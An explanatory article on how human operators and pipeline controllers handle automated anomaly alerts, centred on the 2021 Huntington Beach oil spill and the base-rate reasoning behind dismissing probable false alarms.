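# How human operators respond to automated anomaly alerts from autonomous industrial systems

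## What is an anomaly alert, and who answers it?

An anomaly alert is an automated message that an industrial process or machine is behaving outside its expected range. Refineries, pipelines, power stations, mines and warehouses depend on these alerts because a few people in a control room supervise far more equipment than they could watch directly. An alert may mean that a pump is about to fail, that a pipeline is leaking, or that a thermometer has broken. The operator, who supervises the equipment and answers the alert, has to work out which, usually from figures on a screen and often within minutes. Operators often conclude that the instrument or the data link is at fault and carry on. Many of these judgements are correct, but in some serious accidents the alert they dismissed was true.

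Engineers use the word alarm more narrowly than alert. According to exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's guide to the international alarm standard IEC 62682, an alarm is a sound or visible signal to the operator, rather than to an engineer or manager. It indicates a problem rather than a normal event, and it requires a timely response. A limit that only writes a line to a log file is therefore not an alarm. The standard uses the word alert for a less urgent message, which signals a condition that may need evaluation "when time allows", according to the glossary reproduced in the OPC Foundation's *E.2 Terms*. In the broader sense that suits anomaly detection, an alert is any message about unexpected behaviour, and an alarm is an alert that calls for a timely response.

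### From the sensor to the screen

A pump on an oil pipeline may have a temperature sensor on one of the bearings that hold its spinning shaft. A transmitter turns the temperature into an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps. On an instrument with a range of 0 to 160 °C, 11 milliamps means 70 °C. The scale starts at 4 because a cut wire carries no current, so the control system can distinguish a failed instrument from a cold bearing. The IEC glossary calls the resulting message a bad-measurement alarm and gives a reading of 3.8 milliamps as its example.

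The current reaches a control computer near the pump, which converts it back into a temperature and sends the figure to the control room by cable, radio or satellite. An anomaly detector, running in the control room or on the control computer, compares the figure with what it should be, using a rule, physical model or trained model to determine when to raise an alert. If the figure is abnormal, a line appears on the operator's screen, usually with a sound, and the software logs a copy. The current IEC standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), describes the same flow of data from measurement through logic to the operator's display. Any part of this system can fail, including the power supply.

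A driverless truck adds a step to the chain by acting before anyone reads the message. Caterpillar, which makes such trucks for mines, lists other machines, light vehicles, people on foot and loose debris among the possible obstacles in a truck's path. The truck brakes when its sensors detect one. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, cite an incident from January 2015 in which a light vehicle and a driverless truck entered an intersection together. The truck's safety system went into "exception" mode, which applies all the brakes, and the two vehicles stopped 5 to 10 metres apart.

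Driverless farm tractors work similarly. According to *Error*, a support page from the manufacturer Sabanto, a pair of infrared sensors covers three zones in front of the tractor. An object in either of the two nearer zones stops the tractor and pauses the job, and a person then receives a notification. Sabanto instructs that person to watch live video from the front camera before letting the tractor continue, and to consider whether a shadow, rain, snow or fog caused a false detection.

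The two chains end in different human decisions. The pump is still running when the operator must judge whether to intervene, whereas the truck or tractor has already stopped and the person must judge whether to let it move again.

### Three kinds of detector

The oldest and simplest detector is a fixed threshold, such as an alarm that sounds when a bearing passes 79 °C. Engineers usually add a deadband, meaning that the temperature must fall a few degrees below the limit before the alarm clears, and sometimes a short delay. Without these, a reading that hovers around 79 °C sets off the alarm repeatedly. A threshold is easy to understand and test, but it ignores context. A harmless rise in temperature during a normal start can set off the alarm, while a bearing running at 75 °C, ten degrees hotter than last month, does not.

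A detector based on a physical model compares a measured value with a calculated one. For example, engineers can use a pump's speed and flow to compute how much the pressure should rise between inlet and outlet, and the software raises an alert when the measured rise differs from the computed one by more than a set margin. Pipeline leak detection can work the same way, comparing the volume entering the line with the volume leaving it and allowing for changes in the amount stored inside. Such a detector can reveal a fault while every reading still looks normal. It errs when the model no longer fits the equipment, for instance while flow is starting or stopping, or after wear has changed the pump. Sensor faults also cause errors, since an outlet flow meter that reads low produces the same discrepancy as a leak.

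The newest kind of alert comes from a model that engineers train on records of normal operation. The model scores how far new data depart from those records and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Spahic, Hepsø and Lundteigen (2023) explain in *A Novel Warning Identification Framework for Risk‑Informed Anomaly Detection* that training often uses normal data alone because hazardous events are rare and some never appear in the records. Anything unusual scores highly, including a harmless change of routine, so false alarms are common. Methods based only on data also lack causal knowledge, so an alert may come without a reason that the operator could test. Spahic and colleagues add that discarding these false alarms is risky too, since early signs of a real hazard can be lost with them.

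### What can lie behind an alert

The IEC standard divides the operator's task into detecting, diagnosing and responding. It helps to split diagnosis into interpreting the alert and checking that interpretation, because an operator can settle on an explanation ("that sensor again") and dismiss the alert without checking. A dismissal is a decision that an alert needs no protective action, whether or not anyone has checked the explanation. The operator has to check and act within what the standard calls the allowable response time, the longest interval between the alarm and a corrective action that still prevents the consequence.

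Six kinds of cause can produce much the same message on the screen. The examples below are illustrations.

| Cause | Hot-bearing alert from a pump | Stopped driverless truck |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor fault | The probe has drifted and reads 15 °C too high | A misaligned sensor registers the road surface as an object |
| Communication loss | The link drops and the screen shows a gap or an old value | The truck loses its wireless connection |
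| Harmless transient | The bearing warms briefly during a start | A cloud of dust crosses the road |
| Real process fault | The bearing is short of oil | The truck has skidded on a wet ramp |
| Software fault | An update applies the wrong scale to the signal | An update changes how the software classifies obstacles |
| Tampering | An intruder alters the reading or the limit | An intruder sends false position data |

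Burgess-Limerick and colleagues list sensor limitations, disrupted communications, software shortcomings and cyber security breaches among the ways automated mining equipment can fail. Of 53 incidents with driverless haul trucks reported to the Western Australian regulator between 2010 and 2021, ten involved a loss of traction on wet roads.

Some alerts narrow down the possible causes. The standard's terms include an instrument diagnostic alarm, which a field device raises to report its own failure, and a system diagnostic alarm, which reports faults in the control system's hardware or software. But a sensor that drifts within its normal range may trigger neither.

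Operators can misjudge why an autonomous machine has stopped, as happened at a Western Australian mine in December 2019. According to *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286* from WorkSafe WA, the state's workplace safety regulator, a trailer that provided wireless coverage failed and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff believed the trucks had lost communication and sent two operators to drive them away by hand. Both trucks were still connected, but they had stopped because the system was holding a protective bubble around nearby vehicles that had lost contact. When staff deactivated the last of those vehicles, the bubble disappeared, and both trucks sounded their horns and drove forward while the operators were boarding. One operator got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way. WorkSafe WA noted that earlier communication problems may have desensitised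 the operators to the hazard.

### Four outcomes

At any moment the dangerous condition is either present or absent, and the detector either raises an alert or does not, which gives four possible outcomes.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | True alarm | False alarm |
| No alert | Missed event | Correct silence |

A nuisance alarm is something else again. It is correct but needs no action, or it repeats without adding information.

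Lowering the limit that triggers an alert reduces missed events but increases false alarms. Suppose that a healthy bearing gives readings that scatter around 70 °C in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 °C, that a failing one gives readings around 82 °C with the same scatter, and that the system takes one independent reading an hour. With the limit at 79 °C, a healthy bearing crosses it on 0.13% of readings, or about 12 times a year, and a failing bearing stays below it on 16% of readings. Lowering the limit to 76 °C cuts those misses to 2.3%, but raises false alarms to about 200 a year from this one sensor. The share of alerts that are true also depends on the base rate, which is how often bearings fail.

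A more precise instrument eases the conflict between false alarms and missed faults. If the scatter were 1.5 °C instead of 3, the 76 °C limit would produce one false alarm every three or four years and miss almost nothing. Pollard (2023), in a presentation on collision warnings for mine vehicles, explains that when a system locates vehicles imprecisely, designers enlarge the detection zones to compensate, and drivers then get many nuisance alarms.

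### Compliance and reliance

Researchers distinguish between complying with a detector and relying on it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, define compliance as taking the action that an alarm calls for, such as slowing a pump when its hot-bearing alarm sounds. They define reliance as accepting the absence of an alarm as evidence that all is well. For example, a pipeline controller is relying on the detector if they see no leak alert all night and so never compare the inflow with the outflow.

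Both compliance and reliance can be excessive. A person who obeys every alert without confirming it will shut down healthy equipment, and one who stops monitoring because the screen is quiet will overlook whatever the detector misses. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, whereas missed events lead people to monitor more closely and rely less on the detector. Drnec and colleagues prefer the terms "compliance" and "reliance" to "trust" because they describe behaviour that an observer can record. Trust is a poor guide to what people do. In some studies people reported high trust in an automated system and still chose to work manually, and in others they used a system they distrusted, particularly under heavy workload.

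### Who answers

In a refinery or chemical plant, alerts usually go to a board operator, who sits at a console and can send a colleague outside to look at the equipment. On pipelines this person is called a controller, and in American regulation "operator" means the company. Material from the Iowa Utilities Commission therefore defines an alarm as a signal to the controller that equipment or processes are outside safety limits set by the operator. The federal rule for oil and other liquid pipelines, reproduced in eCFR's *Control room management*, requires each company to define a controller's authority and duties when something abnormal appears. At least once a month, the company must identify the safety-related measuring points that have given false alarms or had their alarms inhibited. At least once a year, with no more than 15 months between checks, it must review each controller's workload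 to make sure controllers have enough time to analyse alarms and react.

The controller of a driverless fleet is further from the equipment. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote one controller who said each controller handles about 25 trucks on average. These controllers have no direct information about the state of the roads and depend on people in the pit to report it. Mining companies are also moving these jobs from the mine to remote operations centres, which makes the problem worse.

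Maintenance teams treat alerts as a record rather than a call to act. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends analysing alarm and error reports as part of maintenance, as an indication of how the system is behaving. Guidance from HSE, the British Health and Safety Executive, suggests logging minor instrument discrepancies instead of sending them to the operator as alarms, and adds that someone may then need a procedure for assessing the log so that repairs happen in time.

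### Warnings and automatic shutdown

An alarm prevents harm only if a person responds, whereas a trip is an automatic shutdown that puts the equipment into a safe state when a measurement passes a limit. The pump might have an alarm at 79 °C and a trip at 95 °C. HSE advises that the trip system should be sufficiently independent of the ordinary control system, which may mean separate sensors, wiring and logic. If the two systems shared a sensor, a single fault could disable both the warning and the shutdown.

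Designers also count on people, within limits. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm as part of the protection against a major accident only if the arrangement includes the sensor, the signal, the operator's response and the equipment that carries it out. HSE's guidance on control systems typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action on one demand in ten. It accepts a rate as low as one in a hundred only where exceptional care has gone into alarms, instructions and training. These rates are planning assumptions, not measurements. If a bearing overheats dangerously once a year and the operator fails one time in ten, the danger goes unchecked about once a decade. Adding an independent trip that fails one time in a hundred would reduce that to about once in a thousand years.

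After an automatic shutdown, a person must still judge whether the equipment can safely restart. HSE advises that trips should not reset themselves without adequate justification. The two trucks at the Western Australian mine, however, resumed by themselves as soon as the condition that held them had cleared.

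## What happens when operators dismiss a true alert?

On 1 October 2021 a leak alarm sounded in the control room of an oil platform off Huntington Beach, California, and the controllers decided it was false. Seven more leak alarms followed over the next 13 hours, and the crew restarted the pipeline seven times before shutting it down for good. About 588 barrels of crude oil escaped, and the damage and clean-up cost an estimated $160 million.

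The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the night of the oil leak in *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024). The crew responded to the alarms by stopping the pump, inspecting equipment, comparing meter readings and sending out a boat, but they kept returning to their first explanation for the alarms.

### How the software detects a leak

The San Pedro Bay Pipeline runs about 17 miles, mostly along the seabed, from Platform Elly to the Beta Pump Station in Long Beach. Beta Offshore, a subsidiary of Amplify Energy, operated it from a control room on the platform. Leak detection software received flow, pressure and temperature readings and sent a result back to the control system every ten seconds, according to the *Notice of Probable Violation* (2023) from the federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration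 (PHMSA).

The software's main method is a volume balance, with pressure and temperature readings showing how much oil the line is storing. Suppose that in one hour 500 barrels go in, 470 come out, and the pressure rises enough to pack another 10 into the pipe. Then 20 barrels are missing:

500 − 470 − 10 = 20

One such figure is weak evidence of a leak because meters have errors. Random errors partly cancel over time, but a leak adds to the running total every hour (20, 40, 60). The software therefore has a short-term limit, which catches large leaks quickly, and a long-term limit for smaller ones. Beta's procedure for calculating the total by hand also used two limits, 5% over an hour and 1.5% over a day. A faulty flow meter can make the total grow too.

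The pumps stopped automatically if the pressure fell abnormally low, but that protected only against a very large leak. The response to any smaller leak depended on the controllers.

When the imbalance passed a limit, the software sounded an alarm, displayed an estimated leak location, and produced a summary and a graph of the imbalance over the last 200 scans. The controllers could also watch figures labelled lambdas, which rise as a leak becomes more likely. The location estimate was weak because the software inferred it from only two pressure meters, one at each end of the line. Beta's spill plan gave its accuracy as 5% of the distance between the meters, or nearly a mile, for leaks larger than 20% of the flow. Smaller leaks produced larger errors.

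The controllers could therefore infer from an alarm that oil was probably going missing between the two ends, but they could not reliably infer where, or whether something other than a leak had upset the readings.

### The first alarm

The controllers already had reasons to expect odd readings that day. A platform tank that separates water from oil had malfunctioned, and the mixture in the pipeline had reached about 50% water instead of the usual 0.5%. The crew fixed the tank at about 16:00. Communication-loss alarms, which sound when the link between platform and shore drops out for at least ten seconds, had also sounded all day, six of them within two hours.

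At 16:10 the leak alarm sounded, and the screen showed the location as Mile 0, which is Platform Elly. The dayshift controller told investigators he was "thinking that it was just a regular loss of communication". The nightshift controller, who had got up early to help with the tank, took Mile 0 to mean the leak was on the platform, not under the sea. Both controllers knew about the water and assumed it had set off the alarm.

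They left one pump running for an hour and watched the lambdas rise, which worried them enough to stop the pump at about 17:10. But they left the valves open, let the line settle for half an hour and began pumping again. According to PHMSA, the nightshift controller later said that controllers learned to clear alarms this way and that he had done it many times. The software's manual told them to check the trend graphs instead.

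### Seven restarts

The same cycle continued through the night. The times below are approximate.

| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | What the crew did | Pump restarted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | 17:10 | Watched the lambdas, then let the line settle | 17:40 |
| 17:52 | 17:53 | Inspected the platform | 19:03 |
| 19:15 | 19:42 | Rebooted the leak detection software | 20:29 |
| 20:39 | 20:43 | Waited half an hour, then changed flow meters | 21:12 |
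| 21:23 | 21:24 | Found no fault in meters or valves on the platform | 21:44 |
| 22:01 | 22:33 | Left the pump off for 42 minutes | 23:15 |
| 23:30 | 02:20 | Calculated the balance by hand, then sent a boat | 05:11 |
| 05:28 | 06:04 | Sent the boat again in daylight | Not restarted |

A new leak alarm followed every restart within 10 to 17 minutes. That pattern alone could not prove there was a leak, because flow and pressure at the two ends diverge for a few minutes whenever a pump starts, and a detector that handles start-ups badly might raise an alarm each time. Unlike a leak, however, a start-up disturbance fades as the flow steadies. The 19:15 alarm had still not cleared when the controller stopped the pump at 19:42, 39 minutes after starting it.

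The crew looked first at the platform because the alarm placed the leak at Mile 0. After the second alarm, the nightshift controller, now in charge of the console, asked colleagues to inspect the pumps, the meters and the pipe down to the waterline. They found no oil, which strengthened the belief that the alarms were false. But the inspection covered only the short part of the line above water, and PHMSA points out that the software monitored only the pipeline, not the other equipment on the platform.

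The controller did not tell the supervisor on duty until after the third alarm, three hours after the first. They called in the off-duty pipeline superintendent, who went to the pump station on shore and rebooted the software. The alarm cleared, the controller restarted the pump, and the alarm came back ten minutes later. At 21:12 the controller switched to the other flow meter in case the first was faulty, but another alarm sounded 11 minutes later.

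After the seventh alarm the crew kept the pump running to calculate the balance by hand. From about 00:20 to 02:20 they read the flow meters at both ends every half hour and found that 16 to 20 barrels an hour left the platform but did not reach Long Beach. During the night the superintendent also had the controller put the software into "sleep" mode, a maintenance setting that disables leak detection and its alarms. The controller had never done this before and followed instructions over the telephone.

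A loss of 20 barrels in an hour exceeds the procedure's 5% limit only if the line carries less than 400 barrels an hour, so the hourly limit was a poor test for a slow leak. Beta also intended the hand calculation only for when communications between platform and shore broke down, and PHMSA found that they had not. The same document required an immediate shutdown if a leak alarm sounded.

The crew stopped the pump, and at 02:34 they called a contractor to send a boat along the route. The boat's crew searched in darkness from about 03:30 to 05:10, using a spotlight and flashlights and trying to smell oil. They found nothing, and the controller restarted the pump at 05:11. Because the searchers had little chance of seeing oil at night, their failure to find any was weak evidence that there was none. In its indictment of the companies, the U.S. Department of Justice (2021) listed this restart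 separately, alleging that they had relied on the failure of people in a boat to find oil in the dark.

The dayshift controller returned at about 05:50, stopped the pump for the last time at 06:04 and asked for a search in daylight. The boat set out along the line at about 07:10, and by 08:09 its crew had found a sheen about 60 feet wide and 1.5 miles long. No one closed the valves to isolate the pipeline until then.

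### What the controllers could have known

Some of the strongest evidence never reached the control room. At 18:13 on the first evening, a ship's crew saw oil on the water and reported it to the Coast Guard, then to the National Response Center, which takes spill reports for the federal government. A satellite image taken at 18:58 showed a possible slick less than three miles from the pipeline, and the agency that spotted the slick reported it at 01:57. Nobody told Beta about either report, because the source of the oil was still unknown.

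The controllers also did not know that the pipe was damaged. In a storm on 25 January 2021, two container ships, the *MSC Danit* and the *Beijing*, had dragged their anchors across it. The anchors displaced a 4,025-foot section by up to 105 feet, and cracks then grew through the wall for eight months. Neither the ships' crews nor the staff directing sea traffic alerted the company, so the controllers had no special reason to expect a leak that day. The NTSB compared the records only later, and found no correlation between communication-loss alarms and leak alarms.

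The controllers did have sufficient reason to stop and isolate the line. Beta's emergency procedure instructed them, in bold red letters, to shut down the pipeline if they suspected a leak or the software indicated one, and then to close valves at three locations. They did not need to confirm the leak first. They had also seen the lambdas rise over an hour of steady pumping, and by 02:20 they had measured a shortfall without using the software. This ruled out a software error, although the crew still depended on the flow meters being right.

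In a statement that Hart Energy quoted, Amplify blamed the software, which it said was wrongly indicating a leak at the platform, where staff could find none. The wrong location explains why the crew searched the wrong place, but not why they kept pumping after finding nothing. Bill Caram of the Pipeline Safety Trust, an advocacy group, accepted in Claims Journal's *Indictment Says Company Ignored California Oil Spill Alarms* (2021) that leak detection gives false positives, but still called the restarts reckless.

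Ramanan Krishnamoorti, a pipeline expert at the University of Houston, argued that experienced staff would have seen the leak in the pressure and flow readings. Insurance Journal's *Safeguards for Leaking California Oil Pipe's Not Fully Working* (2021) includes his comment and reports that Beta had described its leak detection as not fully functional. His criticism is fair for the steady shortfall after midnight but less fair for the early evening, when repeated stops and starts were disturbing the same readings and the crew blamed the water for anything odd.

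### Why they kept dismissing the alarms

The NTSB attributes the leak to anchorages that were too close to the pipeline. It names insufficient training as a cause of the larger spill, because the controllers did not shut down and isolate the line in response to the alarms. The water in the pipe, the wrong location and the frequent earlier communication-loss alarms contributed to their response.

Neither controller had formal training on the leak detection software. Amplify said the available course was for people who maintained the software and was not relevant to its users. Beta's emergency procedure called for an annual shutdown simulation, but the company could not produce records of one for the previous five years. The nightshift controller had worked offshore for over 43 years and had seen false leak alarms on this pipeline, but the controllers had no simulator on which to practise responding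 to a true one.

Beta had upgraded its communications in 2020 to reduce the communication-loss alarms, but the alarms continued. At the NTSB's public meeting on the accident, board member Bruce Landsberg said that constant alarm problems desensitise controllers, according to Courthouse News' *Dragging anchors, lack of training led to 2021 SoCal oil spill*. The dayshift controller's account supports this, since he said that communication loss "happens to us all the time". A single accident cannot show how strong the effect is; that requires experiments. Beta also had no records of how often its alarms were false. The federal rule requires a monthly review, but the company told PHMSA that it re-evaluated its alarms regularly and kept no records of the re-evaluations.

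The NTSB gave less weight to fatigue. The dayshift controller had slept only about two hours before his shift because wildfires had delayed his replacement. The investigators reasoned that he was still assessing the alarms and acting on them, and that his more rested colleague agreed with him. This reasoning fits the first two alarms better than the later ones. By the 05:11 restart, the nightshift controller had been awake for about 15 hours, and the indictment alleged that the crew was understaffed and fatigued.

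### What an immediate shutdown would have saved

The NTSB concludes that shutting down and isolating the pipeline at the first alarm would have significantly reduced the spill. By its figures, about 34 of the 588 barrels spilled had escaped five minutes after that alarm. Based on the NTSB's times, the pump ran for about seven of the 14 hours between the first alarm and the final stop.

The smaller figure, 34 barrels, is the leak detection software's estimate at 16:15, and it does not predict what a prompt shutdown would have spilled. PHMSA notes that such estimates become more precise only with time. If all 34 barrels had escaped within five minutes, the leak would have been running at about 400 barrels an hour, but the total spill averages about 42 an hour over the 14 hours. Some of the oil may have escaped before the alarm, or the estimate may have been too high. Closing the valves would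 also have left some pressure in the pipe. On 2 October the crew stopped the leak by using the pumps on shore to draw oil out of the line, which took most of two hours. The case for an immediate shutdown is still strong, because every restart pushed more oil into a leaking pipe.

### What changed afterwards

The NTSB made six recommendations:

- Three went to the Coast Guard: move the anchorages away from the pipeline, give traffic staff nationwide an alarm when an anchored ship approaches a pipeline, and set up procedures for warning pipeline companies of possible damage.
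- One asked the Marine Exchange of Southern California, which helps to run the local traffic service, to add that alarm to its own system.
- Two went to PHMSA: audit Beta's drug testing, because the company had not tested the controllers after the spill, and promote pipeline safety management systems.

A safety management system is a company-wide process for finding risks, checking that staff follow procedures and learning from incidents. The NTSB did not ask for new rules on leak alarms, because many already existed. After a 2005 study, it had recommended alarm reviews and simulated leak training, and PHMSA had changed its regulations in response. PHMSA found that Beta had not complied with those regulations. According to the NTSB's *Pipeline Safety Management Systems* (2024), companies with about 85% of US pipeline mileage had adopted safety management systems by July 2024, but many smaller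 companies had not. The NTSB rated PHMSA's response to the recommendation acceptable but had not yet closed it. *Pipeline Safety Management Systems* also links the accident to Enbridge's 2010 rupture in Michigan, which went unrecognised for over 17 hours.

PHMSA kept the pipeline closed until April 2023, when it also alleged ten violations and proposed a penalty of about $3.4 million. Amplify was contesting the findings in October 2023, although Beta had accepted the proposed changes. One change required Beta to define what "immediately shut down the pipeline" meant and when to do it. Another required it to specify who could overrule a controller, because its procedures had not authorized the superintendent to order the software into sleep mode.

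The companies agreed to plead guilty to a federal water pollution offence and pay a $7.1 million fine, plus about $5.8 million in federal costs, according to *3 Companies Agree to Plead Guilty to Federal Offense* (U.S. Attorney's Office, 2022). Under their federal and state plea agreements, Beta must immediately report any leak alarm to California's emergency warning centre, so someone outside the company now hears of an alarm even if a controller dismisses it.

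Beta installed new leak detection software designed for the oil in this pipeline, trained its crews on it, and spent about $180,000 on communications, including new microwave radios. Amplify says communication losses and the resulting alarms have fallen significantly. Beta also planned to add a third controller to each crew for a three-year trial. PHMSA opened a separate case about Beta's control-room procedures in December 2023 and closed it in April 2026, according to its *Enforcement Action Details*.

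## When is it reasonable to suspect the sensor?

The controllers off Huntington Beach were wrong about the leak, but it was reasonable for them to suspect a false alarm. When a danger is rare, most alerts about it can be false even if the detector is good. Dismissing them may still be a mistake, because the right decision also depends on the consequences of an error.

### Why most alerts about rare dangers are false

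Suppose, for illustration, that a pump bearing is in a dangerous state in 1 shift out of 1,000, and that a temperature detector raises an alert in 95% of those shifts and in 5% of the safe ones. Over 100,000 shifts, the bearing is dangerous in 100 and safe in 99,900. The detector catches 95 of the 100 dangerous shifts and raises 4,995 false alarms. Operators therefore receive 5,090 alerts, of which 95 are true, so the predictive value (the share of alerts that are true) is about 1.9%.

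Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It divides the probability of a true alert by the probability of any alert:

P(danger | alert) = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

An operator who dismissed every one of these alerts would be right 98% of the time. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) makes the same argument about cars. Because collisions are so rare, most warnings will be false even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. If false alarms on the pump were cut from 5% of safe shifts to 1%, still only about 9% of alerts would be correct.

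The base rate matters just as much, and it changes with what the plant is doing. If the bearing were dangerous in 1 shift in 100, the original detector's alerts would be true 16% of the time. Such jumps do occur. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety Board's report on an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, cites the oil company Amoco's analysis of 15 years of its operations, which concluded that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than in normal running. Start-ups also bring more false alarms, so the predictive value may not rise as much as the danger. But an operator who has learned in normal running that an alert is "always false" cannot assume the same during a start-up.

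Confidence about the state of the plant can also mislead operators. Kletz's *What Went Wrong?*, a collection of industrial accidents, describes a typical case in which the high-level alarm on a tank sounds, but the operator is sure the tank is empty, ignores the alarm and sends for a technician. By the time the technician arrives, the tank is overflowing because someone left a valve open and liquid meant for another tank flowed in. The operator knows only what the tank is supposed to contain, and the alarm is there for when the plan goes wrong.

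### What a second instrument adds

Suppose the pump also has an independent vibration sensor that gives an abnormal reading for 90% of true temperature alerts and 5% of false ones. It will then confirm about 86 of the 95 true alerts and 250 of the 4,995 false ones. When both sensors indicate a problem, the chance that the danger is real rises from 1.9% to about 26%.

Before any alert, the odds of danger are 1 to 999. The temperature alert is 19 times as common when the danger is present as when it is absent (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 19. The abnormal vibration reading multiplies them by 18, which gives odds of 342 to 999, or a probability of about 26%. An abnormal reading from another independent instrument as good as the vibration sensor would raise the probability to 86%.

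This multiplication is valid only if the instruments' errors are independent, so repeated alerts from one sensor add little evidence. A probe that has drifted 15 °C too high will still read 15 °C too high a minute later. If a false alert repeats 95% of the time and a true one 99% of the time, a repeat multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.04, and the chance of danger stays at about 1.9%. An operator who mistook three alerts from the same probe for three independent warnings would estimate that chance at 87%.

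A repeated alarm is more informative if someone has removed a possible harmless cause since the previous one. At Huntington Beach, the alarm after the software reboot made a temporary software glitch less likely, and the one after the change of flow meters was evidence against a fault in the first meter.

### When a probably false alert still justifies stopping

Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and C the cost of an unneeded stop. Let L be the loss from ignoring a real event, over and above what stopping would have cost. An operator who stops the pump wastes C if the alert is false, so the expected cost of stopping is (1 − p) × C. An operator who carries on suffers L if the alert is true, so the expected cost of carrying on is p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

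p × L > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + L)

If the loss is 100 times the cost of a stop, stopping is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The lone temperature alert is above this threshold, with a 1.9% chance of being real. Stopping for 100 such alerts would waste about 98 stops, while carrying on through all of them would cost as much as about 190 stops, because an average of 1.9 of the alerts would be real.

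Doctors use the same rule. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced it to medicine in 1975 as the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor should treat. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (2023), doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lump in the lung. An operator with a possible gas leak is closer to the malaria doctor, since stopping usually does much less harm than the accident would.

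The table gives the point at which stopping the pump becomes worthwhile.

| Evidence | Chance that the danger is real | Stopping pays if L is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature alert alone | 1.9% | 53 × C |
| Temperature alert, abnormal vibration | 26% | 3 × C |
| Temperature alert, normal vibration | 0.2% | 500 × C |

A normal reading from the vibration sensor is therefore enough reason to dismiss the alert in some plants but not in others. If L is 100 times C, the operator can carry on after a normal reading. Over 100,000 shifts, stopping at every alert would waste 4,995C. Checking first would waste 250C on needless stops and lose about 950C on the nine or ten real events that the vibration sensor misses. Checking saves money only if the check is cheap and finished before the damage occurs. If L is 1,000 times C, the operator should stop even when the vibration is normal.

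Nobody knows p, C or L precisely, but a rough ratio of L to C is often enough. If L is 1,000 times C, the threshold is 0.1%, and the temperature alert would justify stopping even if its true predictive value were a fifth of the estimate. C is also easy to underestimate, because it includes the danger of the restart that follows every stop as well as lost production.

With two shifts a day, stopping at every temperature alert, as the rule requires, would shut this pump down about 37 times a year, and fewer than one of those stops would be for a real danger. Few managers would accept that. The sensible response is to improve the detector or fit the second instrument, but letting operators get used to ignoring the alert is cheaper in the short run.

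### Who pays for a wrong decision

The calculation treats C and L as if both fell on the same party, which is rarely true. The company loses production during an unneeded stop, and the operator may have to explain it to a supervisor. Much of L can fall on people who had no say in the decision. The Texas City explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, and the CSB found that most of them did not need to be near the unit during startup. Some worked for contractors who were painting equipment or removing asbestos.

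Dividing the costs in this way raises the company's threshold. Suppose that L is 100 times C but the company bears only a fifth of it. For the company, L is then 20 times C, and the threshold rises from 1% to almost 5%. Carrying on after the temperature alert becomes profitable for the company, although it is a bad decision when everyone's losses are counted. Fines and liability for damage narrow the gap by making the company bear more of L.

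A standing rule can also help, because people set its threshold in advance, when they are not losing production. Beta had such a rule, which was to shut down at any leak alarm, but the controllers did not follow it.

Personal experience, however, discourages operators from stopping the pump. If four crews share the shifts, each operator will receive a true temperature alert about once in six years, after about 50 false ones. A stop will nearly always look like a mistake afterwards, and unsurprisingly, people's response rates tend to follow an alert's predictive value.

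### How often sensors are at fault

The French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation* gives the best-documented count of sensor problems in accidents. Analysts searched the ministry's ARIA database, which held 20,329 accidents at French industrial sites by the end of 2011. They found 640, or about 3%, in which a sensor caused or worsened the accident or a suitable sensor was missing. Of these, 345 occurred in four highly automated sectors (chemicals and pharmaceuticals, food processing, refining and metallurgy), and in 43% of the 345 the problem was a missing sensor. Critical sensor failures accounted for less than 2% of all the accidents in the database.

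That small share does not mean that sensors rarely go wrong. The ministry also cites reliability records from ten international oil groups for 1981 to 2009, in which sensors accounted for 42% of malfunctions in automated control and safety systems, valves and other equipment that carries out commands for 50%, and the control logic for 8%. A French users' association tested 107 automation devices, most of them sensors, and found that 39% did not meet their specifications under reference conditions. The figure rose to 74% when the testers added disturbances, which for a sensor can include heat or magnetic fields. But 95% of the 192 sites in a 2001 survey described sensor failures in operation as unusual or quite rare. A device can fall outside its specification without anyone noticing, which may explain part of the difference.

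These figures support a general suspicion of sensors, but an operator cannot use them to estimate how likely a particular odd reading is to be wrong. The database records only accidents, so it omits the many occasions when someone correctly blamed a sensor and nothing happened.

In chemical and pharmaceutical plants, clogging, fouling or jamming accounted for 34% of the sensor malfunctions with a known cause, and harsh weather for 21%. Across all the sectors studied, over two-thirds of the known causes were human or organisational, such as poor maintenance, bad connections or bypassed sensors. A sensor fault is therefore often a sign of poor maintenance, and nearby instruments may have been neglected too.

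In all four sectors, shutdowns and restarts were more than three times as common among accidents involving sensors as among accidents in general. The ministry suggests this is because companies choose and maintain sensors mainly for normal running. Real faults and false readings are therefore both more likely during start-up, so an operator has good reason to suspect the sensor but also to fear that it is right.

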